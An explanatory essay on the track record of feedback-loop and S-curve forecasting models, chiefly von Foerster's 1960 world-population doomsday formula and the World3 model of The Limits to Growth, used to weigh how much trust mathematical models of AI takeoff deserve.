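# How well feedback-loop and diffusion models have forecast rapid transitions, and how much weight AI takeoff models deserve

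## What these models assume and how a forecast from them can be tested

Forecasters use two families of mathematical model to estimate when a slow change will turn fast, how fast it will go and where it will stop. In a feedback-loop model, a quantity's present level affects its own later growth. For example, more people have more children, and more infected people infect more others. A diffusion model describes how adoption of something new, such as a television or a solar panel, spreads through a population, usually along an S-shaped curve. The two families overlap a good deal because most diffusion models contain a feedback loop, since people buy the thing partly because their neighbours have it.

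Demographers, epidemiologists, market researchers and energy analysts have used these models for decades, so many of their forecasts can now be checked against what happened. Researchers now apply the same mathematics to artificial intelligence. Some fit S-curves to the spread of chatbots. Others write equations for AI takeoff, the period in which AI passes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. These equations assume that AI systems will speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Nobody has yet observed a complete takeoff, so a fair part of the case for or against trusting the equations has to come from how well similar ones forecast population, resources, consumer goods, solar power and disease.

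### Stocks, flows and loops

A savings account has all the basic parts of a feedback-loop model. The balance is a stock, an accumulated amount. Deposits, interest and withdrawals are flows, the rates at which the stock fills or drains. Interest creates a reinforcing loop, which speeds growth. At 5 per cent, £1,000 earns £50 in the first year and £52.50 in the second, because each payment enlarges the balance that earns the next one. If the owner withdraws more as the balance rises, that habit creates a balancing loop, which slows growth. At some balance, withdrawals will match deposits and interest, and the account will stop growing.

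System dynamics, a method the engineer Jay Forrester developed at MIT, builds whole simulations out of such pieces. The compartmental models used in epidemiology are similar. They sort a population into groups, such as susceptible, infected and recovered in the SIR model, and set the rates at which people move between them.

People confuse stocks and flows surprisingly often. In *All models are wrong*, Sterman (2002) describes giving 172 MIT graduate students a graph of the number of people entering and leaving a department store each minute. Of these students, 94 per cent could say when the most people entered, but only 42 per cent could say when the most people were inside, which is when the two lines cross. The same mistake is easy to make with an S-curve, where yearly sales can fall for a long time while the number of owners keeps rising.

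### Growth with nothing to stop it

The simplest way to write a reinforcing loop is

dx/dt = k·x^m

Here x is the quantity, dx/dt is its rate of change, k sets the pace, and the growth exponent m sets how strongly the present level of x feeds back into its growth. The pattern of growth depends mostly on whether m is below, at or above 1. The table gives the length of each doubling in years, starting from x = 1 with k = 0.5.

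| Growth exponent m | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 2.34 | 3.31 | never |
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | never |
| 1.1 | 1.34 | 1.25 | 1.17 | year 20 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | year 2 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−m) times as long as the one before. With m below 1, growth continues forever but the percentage growth rate keeps falling, as it would if each gain made the next one proportionately harder to get. With m equal to 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. With m above 1, the doublings keep getting shorter, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time of 1/((m−1)·k·x₀^(m−1)), where x₀ is the starting level.

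Mathematicians call that date a finite-time singularity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must have failed by then, and it may well fail much earlier. All the regimes make the strong assumption that k and m stay constant and nothing runs short.

The exponent is also hard to measure. An exponential with k = 0.5 and a curve with m = 1.1 and k = 0.453 stay within about 5 per cent of each other for the first four years, while both grow roughly sevenfold. Yet the second curve goes to infinity in year 22, while the exponential stays finite. Any growth equation for automated AI research has this problem, since its most dramatic prediction can depend on a difference that a few years of data barely show.

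### Growth with a ceiling

Add a balancing loop and the result is the logistic equation:

dx/dt = g·x(1 − x/K)

K is the ceiling where the curve flattens, and g is the initial growth rate. While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x rises, the bracket shrinks, reaching zero when x equals K. Additions per period peak when x is half of K. This is the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper.

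The logistic equation packs in more assumptions than its three parameters suggest. The ceiling exists from the outset and does not move. The brake tightens in a straight line as x rises, which makes the second half of the curve a mirror image of the first. Everybody in the population behaves alike. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, point out that there is no general reason for a real process to behave this way: several groups with different habits, or a patchy network of contacts, would produce a brake of another shape. (The Bass model, the standard curve for sales of new durable goods, relaxes one assumption by adding buyers who need no example from others, but it keeps the fixed ceiling.)

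### Two curves that look the same until it is too late

Two logistic curves can both start at 1 with g = 0.5 a year but have different ceilings, such as 100 and 1,000.

| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 16.9 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 35.5 | 51.8 |
| 10 | 60.0 | 129.3 |
| 14 | 91.7 | 523.3 |
| 20 | 99.6 | 956.6 |

In year 4 the two curves are at 6.9 and 7.3, a gap of about 5 per cent, which ordinary measurement error would hide. But their inflection points fall near years 9.2 and 13.8, and they end up a factor of ten apart. By year 4 the bracketed term has slowed percentage growth by 7 per cent under the lower ceiling and by less than 1 per cent under the higher one, and a forecaster would have to infer the rest of the process from that difference.

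A real forecaster has a harder task, because they don't know the true value of g. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.515 on the curve with the ceiling of 100 keeps that curve within about 1.5 per cent of the other for the first four years, so a small error in the growth rate can hide a tenfold error in the ceiling.

A model is identifiable if the available data can distinguish one set of parameter values from another. Statisticians separate identifiability in principle from identifiability in practice. A logistic curve is identifiable in principle, since three exact readings fix its three parameters, but it may not be in practice because real readings contain noise. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports a test on synthetic logistic data in which readings from the early and middle parts of the curve left an extremely wide confidence region for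 the ceiling. Readings from only the middle and late parts left the growth rate and starting level poorly determined.

If the curve might not be logistic, early data cannot reveal the ceiling even in principle. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves that all follow the same exponential until x reaches half the ceiling. Even infinitely many noise-free readings below that point would not separate a low ceiling from a high one. That example is artificial, but they also simulate an infection in two groups, one with 10 per cent of the population and the other with 90 per cent. Two quite different settings for immunity and incubation produce matching case counts for 18 days, after which the counts diverge sharply. Technology adoption plausibly works like this too, because early figures come from enthusiasts, who may have little in common with the people who decide how high the curve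 eventually goes.

Software will still estimate a ceiling from data that stop before the bend, but Sandberg and colleagues find that such fits tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. (These are the same error for a logistic curve, whose inflection point is at half the ceiling.) They recommend treating the estimated ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect growth to slow early and sharply. Their recurring example is oil. The geologist M. King Hubbert forecast in 1956 that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. US output did peak in 1970, but world output kept growing past Hubbert's dates and past those in a long series of later papers announcing that the peak was near.

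Outside knowledge helps, though it is hard to say how much. In one experiment, Sandberg and colleagues estimated a ceiling whose true value was 1 from five noisy readings taken before the inflection point, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they supplied it. These results are less reassuring than they look, because the starting assumptions ruled out any ceiling above 2, a limit that a forecaster of a new technology would have to justify, and because the estimate from any single run was much more uncertain than the averages suggest.

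### Why a good fit is the weakest test

A modeller can check a model in several ways. The easiest is to see how closely it fits data the modeller already has. A hindcast runs the model forward from a past date, over history that its builders could already see. An out-of-sample forecast is fixed before anyone knows the outcome. A baseline comparison shows whether a simple method, such as continuing the recent trend, would have done as well. Sensitivity analysis varies the assumptions, singly or together, to find which ones affect the result most.

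A model can fit the data and still be wrong, although fit is the test modellers quote most readily. In the two-ceiling example, both curves fit and at most one is right. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) explain in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that a correct model's output will match the data, but a match does not prove the model correct. Differently built models can give the same output, and two errors inside one model can cancel without anybody noticing.

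The system dynamicist Yaman Barlas showed in *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws* that a model with a faulty structure can still fit the data. Barlas simulated an epidemic in a growing population where people lose their immunity and fall ill again, so that cases rise and fall about every 32 months. Barlas then treated the simulation as reality and built three models of it with deliberate faults. One replaced births with a constant inflow of 23 people a month. In another, Barlas made immunity permanent, which removed the feedback loop that caused the cycles, then reproduced the cycles by tuning the birth rate and other parameters. All three models matched the simulated case numbers well enough to pass the standard comparisons.

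The models did much worse when Barlas tested them outside normal conditions. Halving fertility in the simulated reality only made the upward trend less steep. In the model with permanent immunity, the same change lengthened the cycle from 35 months to 60, a sign that the model produced its cycles through the wrong mechanism. Tests like this are much more useful than checking fit, but they require some idea of how the real system would respond. Barlas could find that out because he had built the simulated reality as well as the models, but for a transition without precedent the modeller has to guess.

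Sensitivity analysis has a similar limit. It can show that a forecast depends on one poorly measured number, but not that the number is right. Modellers also usually vary only the parameters. According to Sterman, results are usually far more sensitive to the model's boundary, meaning what it includes and leaves out, and few people test that. In Sterman's example, some economists model mineral exploration as drawing on an unlimited supply in the ground, while some geological models take technology and extraction rates as given and so leave out the effect of prices on both. Changing the parameters of either kind of model will not add the feedback loop it leaves out.

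### Testing against the future

Hindcasts are sometimes a stronger test than fit to the data used for tuning. A common version tunes the model on the earlier part of the data and checks it on the later part. Oreskes and colleagues object that the check typically goes badly and the modeller then adjusts the model further, so the later data are used for tuning too. Even a modeller who makes no such adjustments knows roughly what happened, and chose the model's structure with that knowledge.

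An out-of-sample forecast removes the problem. Hydrologists have a tradition of checking old groundwater models' predictions years later, which they call a post-audit. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five such studies in which none of the models had predicted accurately. Either the modellers had misconceived the system, or conditions had changed in ways they did not anticipate, and several had tuned their models on records too short to cover the range of possible conditions. Five studies from one field are a small sample, and groundwater has no special similarity to AI. But these were physical systems with well-understood equations, so they ought to have been easier to forecast than AI.

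An error of 30 per cent five years out could be good or bad, and the only way to tell is to compare it with the error of a simple baseline. Sandberg and colleagues quote a standard rule from the forecasting literature: "Use a simple representation of trend unless there is strong contradictory evidence." In the two-ceiling example, a forecaster in year 4 who extended exponential growth at 50 per cent a year, compounded continuously, would predict 20 for year 6. The true values are 16.9 with the lower ceiling and 19.7 with the higher one, so the prediction is fairly close in the first case and almost exact in the second. For year 14 the same method predicts nearly 1,100, against true values of 92 and 523. A trend line is therefore hard to beat until the curve bends, after which it is useless. An S-curve can add the timing and height of the bend, but early data do not reveal either.

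System dynamicists have tended to judge their models by a different standard. In 1980 Forrester and Peter Senge published what became the field's basic list of tests. Zagonel and Corbet, in *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, count 17 of them, covering a model's structure, behaviour and policy implications. Balderstone notes that Forrester and Senge wanted people who had not built the model to take part in the testing. Sterman's textbook *Business Dynamics* (2000) reduced the list to 12 and dropped the tests of behaviour prediction. Zagonel and Corbet explain that the field generally promotes its models as tools for learning and explanation, with forecasting a secondary use at best.

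Barlas (1994), in *Model validation in System Dynamics*, argues that a model should produce "right behavior for the right reasons", so a modeller should examine its structure first and then its output, looking for patterns such as trends and periods instead of exact values. Barlas concedes that for a single boom and bust, or an S-curve cut off partway, practically no standard statistical test applies and the modeller has to compare the main features by eye. An AI takeoff would be a one-off transition of this kind. A later survey by Barlas, *Formal aspects of model validity and validation in system dynamics* (1996), found little effort in the field explicitly devoted to validation.

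Sterman (1983) argued in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models* that no single test could settle whether a model is valid, and that confidence has to build up along many dimensions. That seems right, but a model still needs the test that matches its use. A model used to teach managers about delays doesn't need its dates checked unless its builders publish them and other people plan around them.

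### Forecasts and conditional projections

Modellers whose numbers turn out wrong often reply that they never made a forecast, only a conditional projection. In a conditional projection, the modeller works out what follows if certain assumptions hold, without claiming that they will. This defence is sometimes valid and sometimes just an excuse, and it is usually possible to tell which.

Suppose a health ministry projects 10,000 cases if people keep meeting at the present rate. People read the projection and stay at home, and only 2,000 cases occur. This doesn't make the projection wrong, since it assumed an unchanged contact rate, and it may have done a lot of good. The model can still be tested by rerunning it with the actual contact rate. If the result is near 2,000, the model has passed a test, though a weaker one than a forecast because the answer is already known. If it is still near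 10,000, the change in contact rate does not explain the error.

The defence becomes an excuse when the modeller adds the condition afterwards, or words it so vaguely that nobody could tell whether it was met. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of someone who says "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper" and then goes out in the rain because of a death in the family. The statement was incomplete, and it would be unreasonable to call it false. But if we allow enough unstated exceptions, no outcome could count against it. Publishing many scenarios creates a related problem, because one of a dozen will probably be close to the actual outcome however good or bad the model is. And if the stated condition never occurs and nobody reruns the model with the real inputs, the projection has not been tested.

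Four questions will therefore do most of the work in judging any particular case.

- What did the modellers forecast, and when? The answer should include the date of publication, the quantity, any conditions they attached, and how much of the curve they had already seen.
- Which parameters drove the result, and did those come from measurement, from fitting or from judgement?
- What happened? If the modellers attached conditions, this includes whether the conditions held.
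- Did a simpler method do as well? The comparison is only fair if the simpler method uses the data available on the day of the forecast.

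## World population and the forecast of infinity in November 2026

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in the journal *Science*. They forecast that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. That day has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. This is an unusually clean test of an equation with a finite-time singularity, because they published their formula, its error margins and its date 66 years ahead.

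### The formula and where it comes from

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The root-mean-square difference between the curve and the estimates was about 7 per cent.

The formula follows from the growth equation of the previous section with m close to 2. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle, and this gives the logistic curve. The three authors assumed the reverse for humans. People communicate, so a larger population can form a stronger coalition against hunger and disease, and its percentage growth rate rises. If that rate is proportional to N, then

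dN/dt = a·N²

Dividing both sides by N² shows that 1/N falls by the same amount, a, every year. It therefore reaches zero at some date T, when N becomes infinite. This gives 1/N = a(T − t), or N = 1/(a(T − t)). The fitted power of 0.99 corresponds to m = 1 + 1/0.99, or 2.01.

Each doubling then takes about half the remaining time. With 67 years to go in 1960, the next doubling would take about 33 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the population would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

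### How seriously the authors meant it

The fitted date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke. He added that the original paper gives the date a margin of 5.5 years either way.

According to MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, von Foerster had trained as a magician, defended his paper in *Science* without ever breaking character, and never wrote about human demography again. MacEachern reads the paper as an argument that humanity should deliberately lower its birth rate. If that reading is right, the forecast was a warning that von Foerster and his coauthors hoped would prove wrong.

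But they also made a real claim about accuracy. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30, and wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". Much of that improvement comes from being nearer the date. As a share of the time left, the error would have fallen from about a quarter for Charlemagne to about 15 per cent for them. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove that in a version of this kind of equation that includes randomness and was written for AI research, relative uncertainty about the time left does not shrink to zero as the singularity approaches, even if the forecaster knows the parameters. All of these calculations assume that the curve will continue.

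### The forecast against the count

The table compares the formula's mid-year values with United Nations figures, in billions. The UN figure for 2026 is a projection. The last two columns give average yearly growth since the year in the row above.

| Year | Formula | UN | Formula ÷ UN | Growth, formula | Growth, UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.93 | | |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.89 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
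| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.96 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 1.14 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 1.60 | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 | 58 | 60% | 0.9% |

For three decades the formula underestimated the world's population. Umpleby's list of follow-ups in *Papers on World Population* includes his 1987 note in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to MacEachern (2026), in *Scientists predicted Friday Nov. 13, 2026 would be 'Doomsday'*, the population did not fall below the formula's forecast until around 1993.

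The formula needed growth to keep speeding up, but actual growth peaked in the 1960s. The growth columns show that it fell below the formula's rate around the mid-1970s, when the formula required 1.9 per cent a year and rising. By then the population was more than 10 per cent above the formula's figure, and it took nearly 20 years of slower growth to close that gap. This is another example of the stock-and-flow confusion, since people who checked the total saw a forecast on schedule long after growth had fallen below the required rate.

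Later papers disagree about when world population began to diverge from the forecast. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the start of the divergence within a few years of the forecast's publication, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says it was evident from the late 1970s. *Hominid evolution* (2010) still found no clear deviation half a century after the forecast, but only by using a later date for infinite population than the original, a change that makes it easier to keep fitting a hyperbola to the data.

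A better check was to recalculate the date from two current numbers, which anyone can do because, when m is 2, the time left equals the population divided by its yearly increase. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner did roughly this in the 1970s. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) recounts that he took a population of 3.7 billion, growing by 74 million a year, and got 54 years from 1972, which is again 2026. (Plain division gives 50 years, but von Hoerner used a slightly lower growth coefficient.) Today's population of 8.3 billion, growing by about 70 million a year, gives nearly 120 years. The date is now more than a century later than forecast, whereas it would not have changed if the population were still on the hyperbola.

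Assuming a constant growth rate gives better forecasts than the formula. The UN now estimates that the population grew by 1.9 per cent a year in the 1950s. Extending that rate from 1960, compounded continuously, gives 4.0 billion for 1975, 6.4 billion for 2000 and 9.4 billion for 2020, each closer to the actual population than the formula's forecast. A forecaster in 1960 had rougher figures, but even a rate of 1.7 per cent would have given 5.9 billion for 2000, compared with the formula's 7.0 billion and the actual 6.2 billion. In 1958, UN demographers, who projected births and deaths by age group, forecast about 6.3 billion for 2000.

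### Why growth slowed

Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, as food, sanitation and medicine improve, and population growth speeds up because birth rates are still high. Birth rates fall later, and growth slows. In the 1960s the average woman had about five children. MacEachern puts the present world average at slightly less than half the 1960 level.

The equation included only the first half of this process, in which more people and better technology reduced deaths. But the same development also brought schooling, city life, contraception and a much better chance that each child would survive, and people chose smaller families. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the model's failure to the absence of any limit on resources. That explanation seems wrong, or at least secondary, because birth rates fell while food supplies per person were generally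 improving. A logistic curve with a ceiling set by food would also have left out the effect of development on birth rates.

Cohen, quoted by Gibbs, complained that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The equation didn't, but in the paper von Foerster and his coauthors did discuss controlling births. They called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would roughly halve the birth rate and bring the average family to just above two children. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult, and their list of proposals included heavy taxes on larger families. Fertility has since fallen by about that much. Some governments used coercion, China's most of all, but fertility also fell across countries that used none. A housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, made a forecast that has held up much better than the equation. In a letter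 of November 1960, which MacEachern found in von Foerster's papers, she wrote that overpopulation would soon solve itself if women could have only the children they wanted.

A modeller in 1960 could have seen signs of this in national records, but few in world totals. Birth rates had already fallen a long way in much of Europe and North America, and demographers had described the transition by the 1940s. Countries still in the fast-growth phase dominated the world total, so adding all countries together hid the pattern that mattered.

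Population forecasts still depend mainly on fertility. The UN expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author expect a peak of 9.0 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They think world fertility may already have fallen to 2.2 children per woman or lower.

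### Later hyperbolas

Several researchers kept the hyperbola and tried to repair it. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for it. He assumed that population always rises to the level that current technology can feed, and that each person has the same small chance of inventing something everybody can use. Technology then grows at a percentage rate proportional to population, and population keeps pace with technology, so dN/dt is proportional to N². Kremer tested this on regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size.

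Kremer also let population growth fall once incomes became high enough, so his model includes a demographic transition. This is an improvement, but he made it about 30 years after growth had peaked, so it is a hindcast. The model explains why a hyperbola might have fitted for so long, but it gave no date that anyone could check.

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) fitted population and economic indices together and found a common singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted it as a transition to a qualitatively new kind of behaviour, which might already have begun.

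Their work also shows that the data only weakly constrain the date. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, reports that they obtained fitted powers of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 when they set the singular year at 2030, 2040 and 2050 respectively. A small change in the power therefore offsets a decade's shift in the date. *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonably good fit even with a date around 2100, using a power of 1.17. The 2050 date has also fared badly as a population forecast, because with a power of 1.14 it implies growth of nearly 5 per cent a year by now, while the actual rate is below 1 per cent. The prediction of a new regime has done better, though it is vague enough that almost any slowdown would have confirmed it.

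Yakovenko himself bends the hyperbola into a peak: 8.23 billion people in 2030, then a decline as steep as the rise, to 5.82 billion by 2062. The curve fits the data from 1700 to 2023 well. But its second half is a mirror image of its first for no demographic reason, and it would require the world to lose 2.4 billion people in 32 years. The UN's count is already above 8.23 billion. (Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, but they stood at 8.06 billion in 2023 and have probably reached his peak by now as well.)

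David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a growth equation with random shocks to estimates of world output, rather than population, from 10,000 BC to 2019. Output reaches infinity at a different date in each simulation, so the forecast is a distribution of dates, with a median of 2047. Roodman did not take the prediction of infinite output literally.

A range of dates reflects uncertainty better than a single day in November 2026, but it covers only the uncertainty within the equation, not the chance that the equation stops applying, as happened with population. It is too early to judge the median date, but the trend is not encouraging. World output grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and has mostly grown by 3 to 4 per cent since. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* finds that a hyperbola fits world output almost perfectly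 from year 1, but the fit ends in 1973.

### Two readings of the failure

The 1960 formula's close fit to past population did not protect it against a change of regime. The table shows its error growing from 4 per cent in 1990 to 60 per cent by 2010. But the fit was also shorter than it looked. Using current estimates, Yakovenko finds that the hyperbola holds only from about 1700 to 2000. Before that, the population followed a slower curve, and growth sped up roughly fourfold around 1700. The 1960 formula gives about 95 million people for year 1, while Johansen and Sornette put the number at approximately 300 million. The record therefore already contained at least one change of regime, which the thin ancient data of 1960 did not show. Better data would have given reason to expect another, but not a way to date it.

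A more charitable reading is that the model described its period well and that nobody meant it to hold near the date when it predicts an infinite population. The first part is fair for the industrial centuries. The second has some support in the paper's subtitle, which makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as before, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim to know the date within about ten years.

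A bigger problem for the charitable reading is that the model failed some 50 years before the singularity. In the mid-1970s it required population growth of 1.9 per cent a year. That was physically possible, since the world had just grown faster, but actual growth fell below that rate. Even a cautious forecaster who ignored the formula's last 16 years would have expected 11 billion people in 2010, when there were 7 billion.

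## World3 and The Limits to Growth

Von Foerster's equation had one reinforcing loop and no balancing loops to slow growth. World3, a computer model that a team at MIT built in the early 1970s, has both kinds, and in most of its runs growth ends in collapse. The team's book, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), sold about ten million copies. In 2021, newspapers in many countries reported that new research had confirmed its forecast.

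World3 grew out of a sketch that Jay Forrester drew on a flight home from a 1970 meeting of the Club of Rome, a loose association of people worried about global problems. Forrester turned the sketch into a model called World2, and his former student Dennis Meadows led the team that built World3 for the Club. Hayes (2012, *Computation and the Human Predicament*) reports that World3 has about 150 equations and more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. Only 33 of the equations describe stocks and flows, and the rest carry information between them, such as the effect of health services on life expectancy.

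### How the standard run collapses

World3 treats the whole world as one place and runs from 1900 to 2100. Its main stocks are these:

| Stock | What fills it | What drains it |
|---|---|---|
| Population, in four age groups | births | deaths |
| Industrial capital (factories and machines) | investment | wear |
| Farmland | clearing of new land | erosion and building |
| Non-renewable resources | nothing | use, which rises with population and wealth |
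| Persistent pollution | industry and farming | slow natural breakdown |

Two reinforcing loops drive growth, one through births and the other through factories, which put part of their output into building more factories. The balancing loops come from the other stocks and have little effect for a long time.

In the standard run, the team kept the parameters at values consistent with 1900 to 1970. The collapse starts with resource depletion. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, explains that the model devotes 5 per cent of industrial capital to extracting resources until nearly half of them are gone. The share then rises steeply because the remaining ores and fuels are poorer and harder to reach. When a quarter of the resources remain, extraction takes 60 per cent of the capital. That leaves 40 per cent for everything else, down from 95 per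 cent, so the same factories supply less than half as many goods.

Lower output means less investment, but machines keep wearing out. Once wear exceeds investment, the stock of capital shrinks, and the same feedback loop that drove growth lowers output further. Farms get fewer industrial supplies and grow less food. Health services shrink too, but in the model this takes about 20 years to affect life expectancy. Population therefore keeps rising for a while after industry starts to decline, then falls as the death rate climbs.

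Extra resources help less than one might expect. The team assumed a stock that would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows by 4 per cent a year, half of that stock is gone in about 45 years. Doubling the stock delays the halfway point by only 15 years, to about 60. In the doubled-resources run, which later researchers call BAU2 (for "business as usual"), industry grows for longer and pollution then causes a harsher collapse.

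In the comprehensive-technology run (CT), resources are practically unlimited, three quarters of materials are recycled, pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter of its 1970 level and farm yields double. In the 1972 version, these changes only delay the collapse until late in the 21st century. The stabilised-world run (SW) avoids collapse, but in that run people also choose two-child families and stop expanding industry.

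None of these runs has a collapse before 2000, and Turner points out that the world economy is still growing that year in every scenario. Critics have nevertheless often claimed that the book predicted a collapse before 2000, and the UN Environment Programme once repeated the claim.

### Thirty years of data

Turner compared the published curves with data for 1970 to 2000. The data included UN population counts, calories per person, an index of industrial production and estimates of remaining fossil fuels. He used electricity consumption and literacy to measure services, and carbon dioxide in the air to measure pollution. The table gives each run's error in 2000, as a percentage of the observed value.

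| | Standard run | CT | SW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| Birth rate | +15 | +5 | −30 |
| Death rate | +40 | −10 | 0 |
| Food per person | −5 | +100 | +25 |
| Industrial output per person | +5 | +35 | +10 |
| Services per person | −5 to +30 | +35 to +80 | +45 to +90 |
| Resources remaining | −25 to −5 | 0 to +30 | −10 to +20 |
| Pollution | +15 | −55 | −55 |

The standard run clearly matches the observed data most closely. Turner found that its typical error over the whole period was below 20 per cent for everything except the death rate. These were out-of-sample forecasts over nearly three decades, and few models of the whole world have done as well.

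Turner concluded that the match gives World3 "a degree of validation", because a serious flaw in one sector would spread through the feedback loops and make the other sectors wrong too. In his own table, though, the standard run's birth rate was too high and its death rate was much too high, and the two errors cancelled to give almost exactly the right population. In Barlas's simulated epidemic, models with the wrong feedback loops still matched the case numbers, which is another reason to doubt Turner's argument.

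The other two runs' failure to match the data is also weak evidence for World3. CT and SW assume enormous changes in technology and policy that nobody made, so they were bound to be wrong. Turner accepts that the comparison tests the scenarios as much as the model.

But the biggest problem is that the loops responsible for the collapse had barely begun to take effect by 2000. On Turner's estimates, between 76 and 91 per cent of the resources remained, well above the level at which extraction costs start to climb. Pollution had roughly tripled since 1970, but in World3 it must reach 40 times the 1970 level before it cuts life expectancy by 10 per cent. The thirty years therefore mostly tested the part of the model that produces growth.

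### What a trend line would have scored

Turner compared the data only with World3 runs, so we can't tell from his figures whether the model beat a simple baseline, though a rough check is possible.

Adding von Hoerner's 74 million people a year to the 1970 population gives 5.9 billion for 2000, about 4 per cent too low. The standard run was slightly closer, partly because its two errors cancelled out.

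For industrial output, whether World3 beats a simple extrapolation depends on which trend the forecaster extends. *The Limits to Growth* reported that industrial output per person had been growing by 5 per cent a year in the mid-1960s. At that rate it would have more than quadrupled by 2000, far more than it actually rose, so World3 easily beats this baseline. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, total output per person grew by about 1.6 per cent a year from 1900 to 1970. Extending that longer trend gives a rise of about 60 per cent by 2000, which is very close to what happened. Total output isn't the same as industrial output, but a forecaster who trusted the long-run average would have learned little from World3 about the next thirty years.

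World3's forecasting record seems strongest on pollution. Carbon dioxide stood at about 326 parts per million in 1970 and 370 in 2000. Turner subtracted 300 from both, because World3 starts with no pollution in 1900, and compared the growth in the remainder with the model's. On that measure, extending the 1960s trend in a straight line gives a figure about 25 per cent too low for 2000, and extending it exponentially gives one about 30 per cent too high. The standard run is only 15 per cent too high. This result is sensitive to the baseline, since subtracting 297, as a later study did, raises the standard run's error to a little over 20 per cent. The World3 team also never said that its pollution variable stood for carbon dioxide. Turner chose carbon dioxide decades later because it had good data and roughly fitted the definition.

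So up to 2000, World3 did about as well as a sensible trend line and somewhat better than a careless one, as one would expect when its parameters came from the 70 years before the forecast began. The energy banker Matthew Simmons, an admirer whom Turner cites, praised the book in 2000 for the accuracy of its trend extrapolations.

### Four futures that nearly coincide

Branderhorst (2020), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, repeated the exercise with data that mostly ended between 2016 and 2018. She used the 2004 version of the model, World3-03, and compared data on ten variables with four runs: the standard run, BAU2, CT and SW. The journal version, which has the same title, appeared under the name Gaya Herrington and led to the headlines of 2021.

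A run counted as a closest match on a variable if it fitted better than the others and passed three tests. Its latest value had to be within 20 per cent of the data, its recent rate of change within 50 per cent, and its typical error since 1990 within 20 per cent. When runs tied, each counted as a closest match. CT was a closest match seven times, BAU2 six, the standard run four and SW three.

These scores differ very little, which the headlines left out. The table gives the percentage error in the latest value for each of the six variables that Branderhorst measured with a single data series.

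| | Standard run | BAU2 | CT | SW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −6 | −5 | −5 | −11 |
| Birth rate | −18 | −12 | −12 | −24 |
| Death rate | +12 | +5 | +3 | +9 |
| Food per person | −13 | −12 | −11 | −8 |
| Human welfare | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ecological footprint | +15 | +19 | +18 | +13 |

BAU2 and CT never differ by more than two percentage points here, and Branderhorst puts the accuracy of global data at no better than about 10 per cent, so the data cannot distinguish between them. Yet BAU2 ends in a collapse from pollution, while in the 2004 version of CT the cost of new technology causes only a moderate decline. World3 therefore has the same two-ceiling problem as a logistic curve.

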